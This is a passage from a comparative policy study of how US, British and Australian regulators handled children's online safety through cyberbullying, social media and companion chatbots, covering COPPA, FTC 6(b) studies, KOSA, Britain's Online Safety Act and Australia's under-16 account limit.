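The states accused Meta of violating COPPA, which Congress passed in 1998. In a later report to Congress, the FTC traced the law to its own work in the 1990s, including workshops in 1996 and 1997. COPPA covers services aimed at children under 13, and general services with "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. These services must get a parent's consent and tell parents what data they collect.

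The actual knowledge test gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. If a company with a general-audience app asks for a date of birth and learns that a new user is 11, it must get her parent's consent or stop collecting her data. A competitor that never asks can say that it doesn't know. The FTC can sometimes show that a company did know. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million after the FTC and New York alleged that YouTube called itself a general-audience site while advertising its popularity with children to toy companies.

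The FTC has twice made major revisions to the rule that puts COPPA into practice. It began one review in 2010. In 2012 its staff surveyed children's mobile apps and found that most told parents little about their data practices, which supported the change already under way. The FTC called one report *Current Privacy Disclosures are Disappointing* and the next *Disclosures Still Not Making the Grade*. From July 2013, the revised rule also protected photos, videos, voice recordings, location and the identifiers that track a device from site to site.

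The next review began in 2019. The Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, and its allies argued that the FTC did not know enough about new threats and should study the companies before changing the rule. The FTC finished the revision in January 2025. Companies now need separate parental consent before they share a child's data for targeted advertising, and they may not keep the data indefinitely. The limit on keeping data had a clear precedent in 2023, when Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that its Alexa assistant kept children's voice recordings for too long. However, the FTC dropped a proposal to limit notifications that draw children back to an app, so the revision did little about compulsive use.

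Both revisions responded to experience, but neither could change the age threshold of 13 or the actual knowledge test, because Congress wrote them into the statute. In 2024 the FTC reported that many social media companies still said they had no child users, which its staff considered an apparent attempt to avoid liability. Most of the companies let teenagers use their services with no account restrictions.

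Chatbots make the actual knowledge test harder to apply, since a child may mention her school year in the middle of a conversation. COPPA concerns the data a company collects, so it does not stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to depend on it, even if her parent agreed to the data collection.

### Two compulsory studies

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer, in writing, specific questions about their business (ZwillGen, *FTC Releases Findings From Investigation of Social Media & Streaming Companies*, 2024). The FTC does not need to suspect a violation. But Jacqueline Ford, an FTC attorney who worked on the social media study, says that the agency cannot use the answers directly in civil enforcement (Sherman, Ford and Solomon, *Social Media Data Practices, with the FTC’s Jacqueline Ford and Ronnie Solomon*, 2024). Confidentiality rules also prevent it from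 saying which company did what.

| | Social media and video study | Companion chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Orders announced | December 14, 2020 | September 11, 2025 |
| Recipients | Amazon (for Twitch), ByteDance, Discord, Facebook, Reddit, Snap, Twitter, WhatsApp, YouTube | Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI |
| Commissioners' vote | 4–1 | 3–0 |
| Length of order | 53 requests | 23 requests, many in several parts |
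| Main subjects | Data, advertising, algorithms, engagement, effects on children and teens | Engagement and revenue, safety testing, characters, age limits, complaints, data |
| Time to answer | 45 days | 45 days |
| Report | September 19, 2024 | No known report by early December 2026 |

The count of 53 comes from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FTC Seeks Information Regarding Companies’ Data Collection, Use, and Advertising Practices* (2021). One commissioner, Noah Phillips, voted against the social media orders because he thought they covered too many loosely related topics. He said they gave up a chance to inform the public in exchange for "the appearance of action", according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC 6(b) Orders Start a Broad Investigation of Privacy Practices*. His criticism resembles Birkland's complaint about fantasy documents.

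The chatbot orders are more pointed. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* requires each company to list the safeguards it considered, say which it adopted and explain why it rejected the others. Companies must also hand over concerns their employees raised about harm. Officials got this kind of evidence about Instagram only after Frances Haugen disclosed it, nine years after Facebook bought the app. The FTC has not said that her disclosures inspired the questions, but the orders cover the material that mattered most in the social media cases.

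In the orders, the FTC also asks how many minutes a day people in each age group spend with a companion, at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles. The median shows typical use, and the 95th percentile marks where the heaviest 5% of users begin. An average would hide these heavy users, who may be most at risk. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 have their own category, which fits the earlier finding that companies often treated them as adults. The FTC also asks what a company does when something a user types suggests that the user is a child, which addresses the weakness in COPPA.

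The FTC justified the study mainly by citing media reports. Its *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* mentions reports that some companies had released companions without adequately checking the risks to children. The orders came four weeks after Reuters revealed Meta's rules on romantic chats with minors, but Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a market study of how companion bots affect children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). In January 2025 the FTC had also referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department.

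Andrew Ferguson, the chairman who launched the chatbot study, had objected to part of the social media report a year earlier. The report criticized companies for using AI to show content that "favors engagement". Ferguson disagreed, arguing that the companies were accurately predicting what people wanted to see. As chairman, he ordered chatbot companies to explain how they try to make conversations longer and more frequent. He may have changed his mind, though he could have asked about the practice without disapproving of it.

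### What the FTC did with the answers

The FTC's social media study took three years and nine months. By the time the agency published *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), 33 states had sued Meta and ChatGPT had been available for almost two years. The report described how companies handled data in 2020, according to IAPP's *FTC's Wiseman discusses groundbreaking report on platforms' privacy, data security practices*. Bedoya (2024) acknowledged in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* that journalists, researchers and civil society groups had already reached similar conclusions.

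In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) valued the FTC's inquiry because the information came directly from the companies. She objected to the recommendations, which she thought could affect free speech and push companies to do things that no law required. That pressure would be greatest on companies already under FTC orders, such as Facebook. She also wanted more analysis before anyone concluded that the recommendations would help consumers.

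In their report, FTC staff told companies that COPPA should be "the floor, not the ceiling" (Hicks, 2024), and also asked Congress to protect teenagers' data. Campaigners used the report to press for two child safety bills, according to Common Dreams, but Congress passed neither that year. The ban on keeping children's data indefinitely matches one of the report's concerns. The FTC proposed that ban in December 2023, before it published the report but after its staff had received the companies' answers, so the study may have contributed to it.

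The FTC gave no date for completing the chatbot study, as Lennett noted at the time. The agency's list of reports had no entry for one in July 2026, and none is known to have appeared by early December. The social media study had also produced nothing public after fifteen months, so this wait is not unusually long. At the same pace, the chatbot report would appear in June 2029, long after companies had replaced the products it described. The FTC asked better questions in the second study, but there is no sign yet that it will publish the answers any sooner.

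### Facebook's auditors

The FTC has more experience with audits. In 2012 it finalised a settlement of claims that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly shared it. The order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have it independently assessed every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC did the early assessments and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017.

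During those two years, Facebook learned that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The quiz had collected data from the people who took it and from their friends. In 2018 Facebook estimated that this could have affected 87 million people.

PwC had examined management's own statement about its controls. An assessor can approve such a statement if the company follows its procedures, even when those procedures do too little to stop an outside developer from misusing data. The FTC received the assessments but did not catch the problem either.

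In 2019 Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty and a much stricter order, which the FTC wrote after seeing the earlier one fail. The assessor must now gather evidence independently, through sampling and testing, and may not rely mainly on what managers say. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance.

The stricter audits found more problems. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had identified several gaps in Facebook's privacy programme. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and Meta challenged the proposal in court. The audits gave the FTC better evidence but no quick way to act on it. They also covered only privacy, so they did not check whether Instagram harmed teenagers in other ways. The auditor in the 2026 Meta settlement and auditors working under California's rules are likewise limited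 to the problems their instructions cover.

### A change of commissioners and priorities

The FTC normally has five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the opposing party, according to BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* reports that in March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". The law let presidents remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026).

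Holyoak and Lina Khan, who chaired the commission in 2024, have also left, so at least four of the five commissioners who approved the social media report are gone. Career staff can preserve what an agency has learned, and Ford had worked in the privacy division for about 11 years when she described the study. But the FTC named different staff to lead the chatbot study, and in 2025 Ferguson told Congress that he planned to cut the workforce from about 1,300 to about 1,100.

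Some of the FTC's experience with social media now lies outside the agency. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (2025), written by two former senior FTC officials and a former official of another consumer agency, appeared two weeks after the study began. It listed options for regulating chatbots, including a duty of care, regular safety assessments that independent auditors could see, protection for whistleblowers and access for researchers. Several of these address problems that officials had encountered with social media. Samuel Levine, one of the three, ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when the agency published the social media report.

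The FTC will not necessarily be slower without its independence, because a president who cares about chatbots can now direct it to act. But its priorities can also change more easily. A commission with no opposing members is also less likely to produce dissents like those of Phillips and Holyoak, which recorded a study's weaknesses for whoever ran the next one.

In 2026 the FTC also took up other questions about AI. In July it asked for comments on a proposed policy about alleged political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). By the end of September it had opened a broad investigation into the safety of AI systems, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents,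 safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

These subpoenas are more powerful than a 6(b) study because they can lead to a case in court. Like the attorneys general's lawsuits, they rest on general consumer protection law. But they came amid public concern about the most advanced models, rather than about children specifically. The FTC had moved on to a newer worry before publishing what it had learned about companions, which is roughly what Orben's cycle predicts.

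### Congress and the Kids Online Safety Act

Congress responded to cyberbullying with a bill named after Megan Meier, which would have made serious online harassment a federal crime punishable by up to two years in prison. It never became law. Congress did pass a more modest measure in 2008, requiring schools that receive federal internet subsidies to teach pupils about cyberbullying and directing the FTC to run a public education campaign on online safety.

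On social media, the main proposal has been the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced in 2022. It would create a duty of care, a legal obligation for platforms to design their features with reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harms to minors, such as eating disorders, compulsive use and bullying. The largest platforms would have to publish yearly reports based on independent audits. The bill orders a study of age verification but does not require platforms to use it.

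Critics feared that officials would use KOSA's duty of care to suppress lawful material, such as material about gay and transgender teenagers. In 2024 the sponsors responded by tying the duty more closely to design features and no longer letting state attorneys general enforce it. The Senate passed KOSA that July by 91 to 3, together with COPPA 2.0, a bill that would extend privacy protection to teenagers under 17 and make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know a user's age. The House did not vote on either bill before the session ended. Senators reintroduced KOSA in 2025, but a House version that December left out the duty of care and would have overridden many state laws.

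Several chatbot bills followed. The GUARD Act, which Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. Chatbots would have to regularly tell users they are not human, and companies could face criminal fines if their products solicited sexual conduct from minors or encouraged suicide. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. The SAFE BOTS Act focuses on warnings, crisis information and prompts to take a break.

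Neither KOSA nor the GUARD Act is known to have become law by early December 2026. In the last detailed account, from October, Huamani and Ortutay reported that children's AI bills were still at an early stage in the Senate. The Trump administration was arguing that regulation, particularly by individual states, could cause American companies to lose their lead in AI.

### Whether Congress failed to learn or could not act

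Blumenthal has been involved in all three episodes, beginning when he pushed for age verification on MySpace as Connecticut's attorney general. KOSA treats product design as the problem, so it holds companies responsible for their designs and does not depend on checking ages. With the GUARD Act, he returned to age verification. He may have done so because the technology has improved, because he thinks no design could make companions safe enough, or because age verification is the tool he knows best.

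Ambrose (2026) is more critical in the ITIF report on chatbot safety, objecting to both blanket bans and age verification. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. *US regulators to use same playbook for battling social-media harms* (Hughes, 2025) also describes officials as reusing their social media strategy. But a ban on companions differs from a ban on social media because a teenager who loses a companion chatbot can still use other AI tools for homework. What teenagers would lose therefore depends heavily on how the law defines a companion.

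COPPA 2.0 is better evidence that Congress learned. It addresses the two defects that the FTC could not fix, and the Senate approved it after more than 20 years of experience with the original law. Many senators had learned by 2024 under Dunlop and Radaelli's definition, but Congress had not learned under Hall's, because the policy stayed the same.

The 91–3 vote may overstate the Senate's support for the bill, because senators who expected the House to stop it could vote for a popular measure without having to live with its effects. Congress can act when it agrees on the problem. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Few people defend such images as free speech. A duty of care covers far more, and the House and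 Senate disagree about whether companies should have one and whether federal law should replace stricter state rules. Disagreement therefore explains Congress's failure on social media better than ignorance does. It is too early to say whether the same is true for chatbots, because the FTC has not published the evidence that might help legislators choose an approach.

| Indicator | Score | Basis |
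|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis changed | Partly | The FTC's questions moved towards safety testing and design, and the Senate passed a duty of care, but no federal law imposes one |
| Legislators dropped failed tools | No | KOSA avoids mandatory age verification, but the GUARD Act would require it |
| Drafting answered court losses | No clear case | KOSA's sponsors narrowed it to answer critics, before any court could rule on it |
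| Legislators built in evidence gathering | Partly | Section 6(b) supplies company data, but the social media report was slow and the chatbot report has not appeared |
| Results led to amendment or repeal | Yes, at the FTC | It updated the COPPA rule after surveys and cases, and rewrote the Facebook audits after they missed a major failure |
| Rules reached the next technology | Partly | COPPA covers data that chatbots collect from children under 13, but not teenagers or emotional harm |
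| Officials measured outcomes | No | Neither study measured whether a federal rule had made children safer |

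## Britain's Online Safety Act and the gap for chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes the kind of duty of care that Congress has debated since 2022. It makes many online services responsible for protecting children, and a permanent regulator, Ofcom, enforces it. Supporters of general duties expect them to outlast any single technology, and companion chatbots are the first serious test of whether they do.

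### From an inquest to an Act

Molly Russell died in November 2017, and her inquest ended almost five years later. The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", according to CYP Now's *Molly Russell*. English coroners do not decide liability, but they can send a report to anyone with the power to prevent similar deaths. Walker's report, *Molly Russell* (2022), was addressed to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. He wanted separate platforms for adults and children and a review of the algorithms that chose what Molly saw, and he gave the companies 56 days to respond, according to ITV's *Social media firms should separate content for adults and children* (2022). He also asked the government to consider an independent regulator and new legislation, according to *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies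 to take action* (2022) by Leigh Day, the family's solicitors.

Ministers had already proposed both. They published a white paper on online harms in 2019, and the bill was before Parliament when Walker wrote. The Act's basic design therefore did not come from the inquest, though Molly's death came before the white paper and could have influenced it.

The Act became law on October 26, 2023, and the government expects it to be fully in force by mid-2027 (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). The duties to protect children took effect on July 25, 2025, more than seven and a half years after Molly died. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) argues that delay was always likely because Ofcom first had to write and consult on dozens of documents.

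### Duties for two kinds of service

Most of the Act's duties fall on user-to-user services, where people can share material with each other, and on search services, which search more than one website or database. Providers must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, content that is harmful to children. They must then take proportionate steps to reduce those risks. Ofcom publishes codes of practice with recommended measures, and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

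The Act requires user-to-user services to prevent children from seeing what it treats as the most harmful content, which is pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services must also protect children from other harmful content, including bullying. A video app, for example, has to consider whether its feed could show a 13-year-old a series of posts about self-harm, and change the feed if so. The Act therefore covers much of what worried officials about both cyberbullying and social media.

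In November 2026, Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the white paper, explained the choice of a duty of care to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He said that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost as soon as somebody has finished writing it (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026, a transcript that the witnesses have not yet checked). His argument concerns what companies must do, but the problem with chatbots arose over which companies must do it, which Parliament defined much more specifically.

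### Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom first set out its position in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), less than three weeks after the Florida lawsuit against Character.AI. The letter mentioned the death of the boy in that case. Ofcom had also just learned that users of a chatbot platform had created "virtual clones" of dead children, including Molly Russell. The letter and Ofcom's later explainer, *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), amount to a series of questions.

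| Question about the chatbot | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Can users share its replies with other users, or talk to it in a group? | It is a user-to-user service |
| Can users create chatbots for other people to talk to? | It is a user-to-user service, and those chatbots' replies count as user-generated content |
| Does it search more than one website or database? | It is a search service |
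| Can it generate pornographic images, video or audio? | It must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from that material |
| Is the answer to all of these no? | The Act does not apply |

When a 14-year-old confides in a chatbot character, the provider's duties under the Act can depend on who created the character, even if the messages she receives are identical. If another user created it and published it in the app's library, the provider must assess and reduce the risk that it will encourage her to hurt herself. If the company's own staff wrote it, and the app has no sharing, searching or pornography, the provider has no duties under the Act. A sexual conversation in text alone would not change this, because the Act does not count it as pornography.

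The Act can cover some functions of a chatbot and not others. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom's view that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are "not generally in scope." An Ofcom official told MLex that chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area and that the regulator would proceed "case by case".

Ofcom was slow to say clearly what it could not regulate. In April 2025 Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Molly's memory, complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the duties on illegal content. The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) quotes him asking Ofcom to "stop dodging the question". Ofcom published its list of exclusions in December 2025, 13 months after the open letter.

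Two investigations that Ofcom opened in January 2026 show the practical effect of this gap. One concerned sexualised images that people made with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Ofcom could investigate X, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The other concerned Novi, a company whose companion chatbot had 100,000 to 300,000 monthly users in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. Ofcom is examining whether Novi's age checks keep children away from pornography. That is a real risk, but most of the concern about companions has been about emotional dependence.

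### Closing the gap for illegal content

In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. Two weeks later the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that work with Ofcom had revealed an "uneven application" of the Online Safety Act to generative AI. They proposed a power to amend that Act, which became part of the Crime and Policing Act on April 29. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the new law also makes it a crime to develop or supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited content.

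Parliament had given ministers the power to close the gap but had not closed it itself. On December 8 the culture department, DCMS, opened a seven-week consultation on which services to cover and what to require of them. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) promises regulations in 2027. Ten months after the promise, the Online Safety Act still imposed no duties on standalone chatbots with no search function.

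The new duties will deal with illegal content, such as child abuse images and encouragement of suicide, and so address the gravest allegation against companion chatbots. They will not cover a chatbot that tells a lonely child it will miss her if she logs off, because that message is lawful. The consultation also asks about image, video and audio generators and about tools that act on a user's behalf, so officials are at least trying to avoid another definition that fits only one product.

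The power is controversial because it lets ministers amend any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to the breadth of the power, but not to its aim. Ministers will be able to fix the next gap sooner, but with less debate than a bill would receive.

### A minimum age of 16

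The government also consulted the public from March to May 2026 on children's lives online. The House of Lords wanted an immediate ban on social media for under-16s. Ministers refused, but accepted a broad power to restrict access in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which also became law on April 29, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. On June 15, they announced a ban.

DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) justifies the decision with the consultation results. Nine in ten parents supported a ban for under-16s, and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not use at least some platforms. Support on that scale makes a ban easier to enforce but does not show that it will work. Ministers said they would follow the Australian model, but it had been in force for only about six months when they announced the ban, so they had little chance to learn from its results.

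The limit will apply from May 26, 2027, under regulations that ministers laid before Parliament in December. DCMS expects it to cover YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, Discord and several others (*Childhood first*, 2026). By default, 16- and 17-year-olds will have an overnight curfew and no autoplay, though they can change both settings themselves. Under the Meta settlement, only a parent can lift the overnight block.

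The age limit applies only to platforms that let users view content from other users and that also have an infinite feed or use certain persuasive features. A private companion chatbot has no other users, so it also falls outside this definition, however persuasive it is. There may be good reasons to treat chatbots separately, since many children use them for schoolwork. But unless ministers make further rules first, a teenager who loses her social media accounts in May 2027 will be able to turn to a chatbot that neither the age limit nor the children's duties cover.

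### Enforcement, and what children report

The UK government's *Growing up in the online world* reports that by the March consultation, Ofcom had opened investigations into companies responsible for more than 90 services. These included file-sharing services and a pro-suicide forum. In September, Ofcom (2026) added Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, to the companies it was investigating.

Ofcom has had more difficulty with feeds. It asked TikTok and YouTube to explain by the end of April how they would make their feeds safe for children. Neither company "committed to any significant changes", Ofcom told LBC, and both maintained that their feeds were already safe. Several of the Act's architects blame Ofcom's caution. Lorna Woods, the law professor who helped devise the duty of care, told the Lords committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act names, such as removing content and checking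 ages. If she is right, Ofcom has turned a general duty back into something like the list that Wright wanted to avoid. Ofcom replies that it must consult, rely on robust evidence and respect human rights law.

Ofcom collected a baseline, which American officials mostly failed to do in the earlier episodes. It surveyed children a few months before the duties began and again four months after. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares what children aged 11 to 17 said in the two surveys about their previous four weeks.

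| What children recalled seeing | March–April 2025 | November–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content on Ofcom's list | 70% | 73% |
| The most harmful types | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Content they thought inappropriate and found upsetting | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom treats the first two differences as no change and the rise in bullying content as significant. The fall in the last row is the most encouraging result. It may mean that children saw less of the worst material, although the second row does not support that explanation. Among children who had seen the most harmful types, the share who had seen them on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while the share for YouTube fell from 32% to 25%.

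Age checks became more common. The share of children with social media profiles who said a service had asked them to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. Among those children, the share who had encountered facial scans rose from 5% before the duties took effect to 28%. A regulator that counted only age checks would have reported a success, even though about as many children as before were seeing harmful content.

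Wright told the committee that a lack of improvement does not necessarily mean the Act has failed, because new harms keep appearing and the Act may be limiting them. That is possible, but Ofcom's survey cannot test it, because the duties began everywhere in Britain on the same day and any comparison group would have to come from another country. Four months is also a short time to judge a law of this size.

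In October, Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), which the Act requires at least every three years. Nine months after the duties took effect, Ofcom again found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Ofcom also recommended adding two types of material, on depression and body stigma, to the Act's priority categories. Few of the American laws described so far require anyone to check whether their definitions still match what children see.

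But the review examines only regulated services. Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2026) covered harmful content on user-to-user and search services, and the before-and-after survey covered only user-to-user services. The Act's own reviews are therefore poorly suited to detecting harm from the chatbots it leaves out. Ofcom's wider research partly fills this gap. Eight in ten British children used chatbots by November 2026 (Ofcom, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026), and an earlier survey found that 11% of young AI users had treated AI as a friend or someone to talk to. These figures measure use, so they cannot serve as a baseline for harm.

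### A law for the last technology, or a regulator that adapts

The gap is good evidence that Parliament wrote the Act for social networks and search engines. ChatGPT had been available for 11 months when the Act became law, so the problem was at least partly foreseeable. Britain's children's design code, later a model for California, already offered a broader definition, since it applies its data protection standards to most online services that children are likely to use. The 2026 age limit drew a similar boundary, although ministers knew about the first gap by then.

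Defenders of the British system can point to how officials found and responded to the gap. Ofcom already had staff who understood the law, and it wrote to companies within weeks of the first prominent chatbot lawsuit. Ministers credited work with Ofcom when they proposed the amending power, and Parliament granted it less than three months after the government's promise. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December. Once the regulations are made, they will also fit into an existing system of risk assessments and fines.

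However, the repair looks quick only when measured from February 2026, 15 months after Ofcom's open letter. The government acted within weeks of the public outcry over Grok's images, which suggests that publicity influenced ministers more than the regulator's analysis did. Ofcom could not extend its own powers, so Britain still had to wait for politicians to act even though it had a standing regulator.

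Kentucky's attorney general had no online safety act to enforce, but could still sue Character.AI in January 2026 under consumer protection law, which covers almost any business. Britain had a more specialised regulator but a narrower law. The British approach should still be better at preventing harm, because it makes companies assess risks before anyone is hurt, while a state has to prove deception or unfairness afterwards. But it can do this only for companies the law covers. On this evidence, general duties help a regulator adapt only if the law also defines broadly who owes them.

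| Indicator | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis changed | Yes | The Act gives companies duties over their systems and does not only punish people who post |
| Legislators dropped failed tools | Partly | Stronger age checks are replacing self-declared ages, but ministers chose a new age limit before they knew how well Australia's works |
| Drafting answered court losses | Does not apply | British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and the chatbot gap came to light through Ofcom's reading of the law |
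| Legislators built in evidence gathering | Yes | The Act requires regular reports on harmful content, though only on regulated services |
| Results led to amendment or repeal | Partly | Parliament took a power to cover chatbots after Ofcom helped to identify the gap, but ministers have not yet used it |
| Rules reached the next technology | Partly | The Act covers chatbots with sharing, search, user-made characters or pornography, but not private standalone ones |
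| Officials measured outcomes | Partly | Ofcom measured children's exposure before and after the duties, without a comparison group and without covering chatbots |

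## Australia's eSafety Commissioner: one regulator through all three episodes

Australia set up a specialist regulator in 2015 to deal with cyberbullying. The same office, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), now enforces a minimum age for social media accounts and rules for companion chatbots. Ofcom, by contrast, received its main online safety powers in 2023, when social media was already the chief worry. eSafety is therefore the clearest available test of whether regulators learn, because a change of institution cannot explain a change in its approach. Its leadership has also been stable, as Julie Inman Grant took over in January 2017 and was still commissioner when the office reported on chatbots in 2026. However, Parliament writes the laws that eSafety enforces, so the office and the politicians may learn different things.

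### Removing one post at a time

The Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act 2015 created the commissioner's office and a complaints scheme for children. Suppose classmates posted humiliating pictures of a 13-year-old girl. She or her parents first had to complain to the social network. If the pictures were still up after 48 hours, the family could complain to the commissioner, who would ask the network to remove them. The commissioner could order some of the largest networks to remove the pictures within another 48 hours, and could also order the person responsible to take them down and apologise.

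This was more practical than Missouri's response, because a victim usually wants the material gone more than she wants the bully in prison. In its early years the scheme received a few hundred complaints a year, and the office usually got material removed by asking. Those removals helped particular children, but they cannot show whether bullying became less common.

The 2015 law required a review within three years. Lynelle Briggs, a former senior public servant, carried it out in 2018 and recommended a single new Act under which companies would do more to prevent harm. The Online Safety Act 2021 followed much of that advice. It extended the cyberbullying scheme to games and messaging services, added a scheme for adults, and cut the time for obeying a removal notice to 24 hours. It also gave the commissioner powers to register enforceable industry codes and to make companies explain their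 safety measures, both of which eSafety later used on chatbots. This is a better record than that of the American states, none of which is known to have changed its school bullying mandate because of an evaluation. However, the Australian review dealt more with gaps in the law than with its effect on children.

The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) reports that a later review of the 2021 Act found the law had fallen behind the technology. In November 2026, Parliament passed another Act that, among other changes, halves the time a service has to deal with a cyberbullying complaint, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The two deadlines now add up to 48 hours, when they could add up to 96 under the 2015 law. Australia was therefore still improving its cyberbullying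 scheme 11 years after that law, whereas Amy Orben's cycle predicts that officials lose interest in an old technology when a new one arrives.

### An age limit for accounts

In August 2023, after eSafety had studied age verification for pornography sites, the government decided not to require it yet because the technology was immature. In November 2024 Parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, about a week after the government introduced the bill and before the results of a government-sponsored trial of age-checking technology were available. eSafety used the trial when it wrote guidance for companies in 2025, so the evidence influenced how the rule worked but came too late to affect Parliament's decision to adopt it.

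The limit took effect on December 10, 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Neither children nor parents face penalties. eSafety concentrated on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law restricts accounts, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

By mid-December, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by early March they had blocked more than 300,000 others, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). But Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 10 to 17. Many children must have had several accounts, and some of those accounts were no longer in use. eSafety warned that the total did not show how many children had lost access or whether any company had complied.

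### An evaluation that began before the rule

eSafety also prepared a much better measure. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. It plans to follow these families for more than two years, with surveys 3, 6, 12 and 24 months after the limit began. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) names Stanford University's Social Media Lab as the lead academic partner and describes other sources of data, including interviews, smartphone tracking and administrative records. A separate government review of the law must take place within two years of its start.

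The evaluation follows a stated pathway from the law to children's wellbeing. Platforms remove existing accounts and prevent new ones. If their age checks work and families support the limit, children should spend less time on the platforms, encounter fewer harms and do more of what helps them develop. Better mental health and calmer family life might follow later. Setting out these steps in advance helps evaluators see where the policy fails. If children sleep no better, for example, that counts against the idea behind the policy only if they actually lost their accounts, because otherwise the idea hasn't been tested.

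The design shares a serious weakness with Ofcom's survey, because the limit began nationwide on one day and left no unaffected region for comparison. Australia could have started in some states before others, as happened with American school bullying mandates, but that would have been hard to enforce online and probably unpopular. The evaluation's 16-year-olds, whom the limit does not cover, are a partial substitute. If their habits change as much as those of younger children, something other than the law is probably responsible.

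eSafety is also evaluating a law that it enforces. Stanford's researchers and an independent advisory group reviewed the first report before publication, which reduces the risk of bias. Still, the office has an interest in finding that any failure lies with the platforms.

### The first three months

In March and April 2026, eSafety surveyed a smaller group again. The results below come from the 803 children who were still aged 10 to 15.

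| Measure | Before the limit | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used social media at least daily | About 61% | About 58% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child used social media but the parent was unaware of it (share of children who used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

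The fall in daily use was too small to distinguish from chance, and eSafety says that use "changed very little". Because the survey followed the same children, it can show what happened to them. Of every 100 children, about 52 had an account before the limit. Three months later, 37 of them still had one and 13 had none. Of those 13, ten were using a restricted platform without an account of their own, and only three had stopped. Another five children had acquired an account since the first survey. (Rounding and unclear answers explain the small remainder.)

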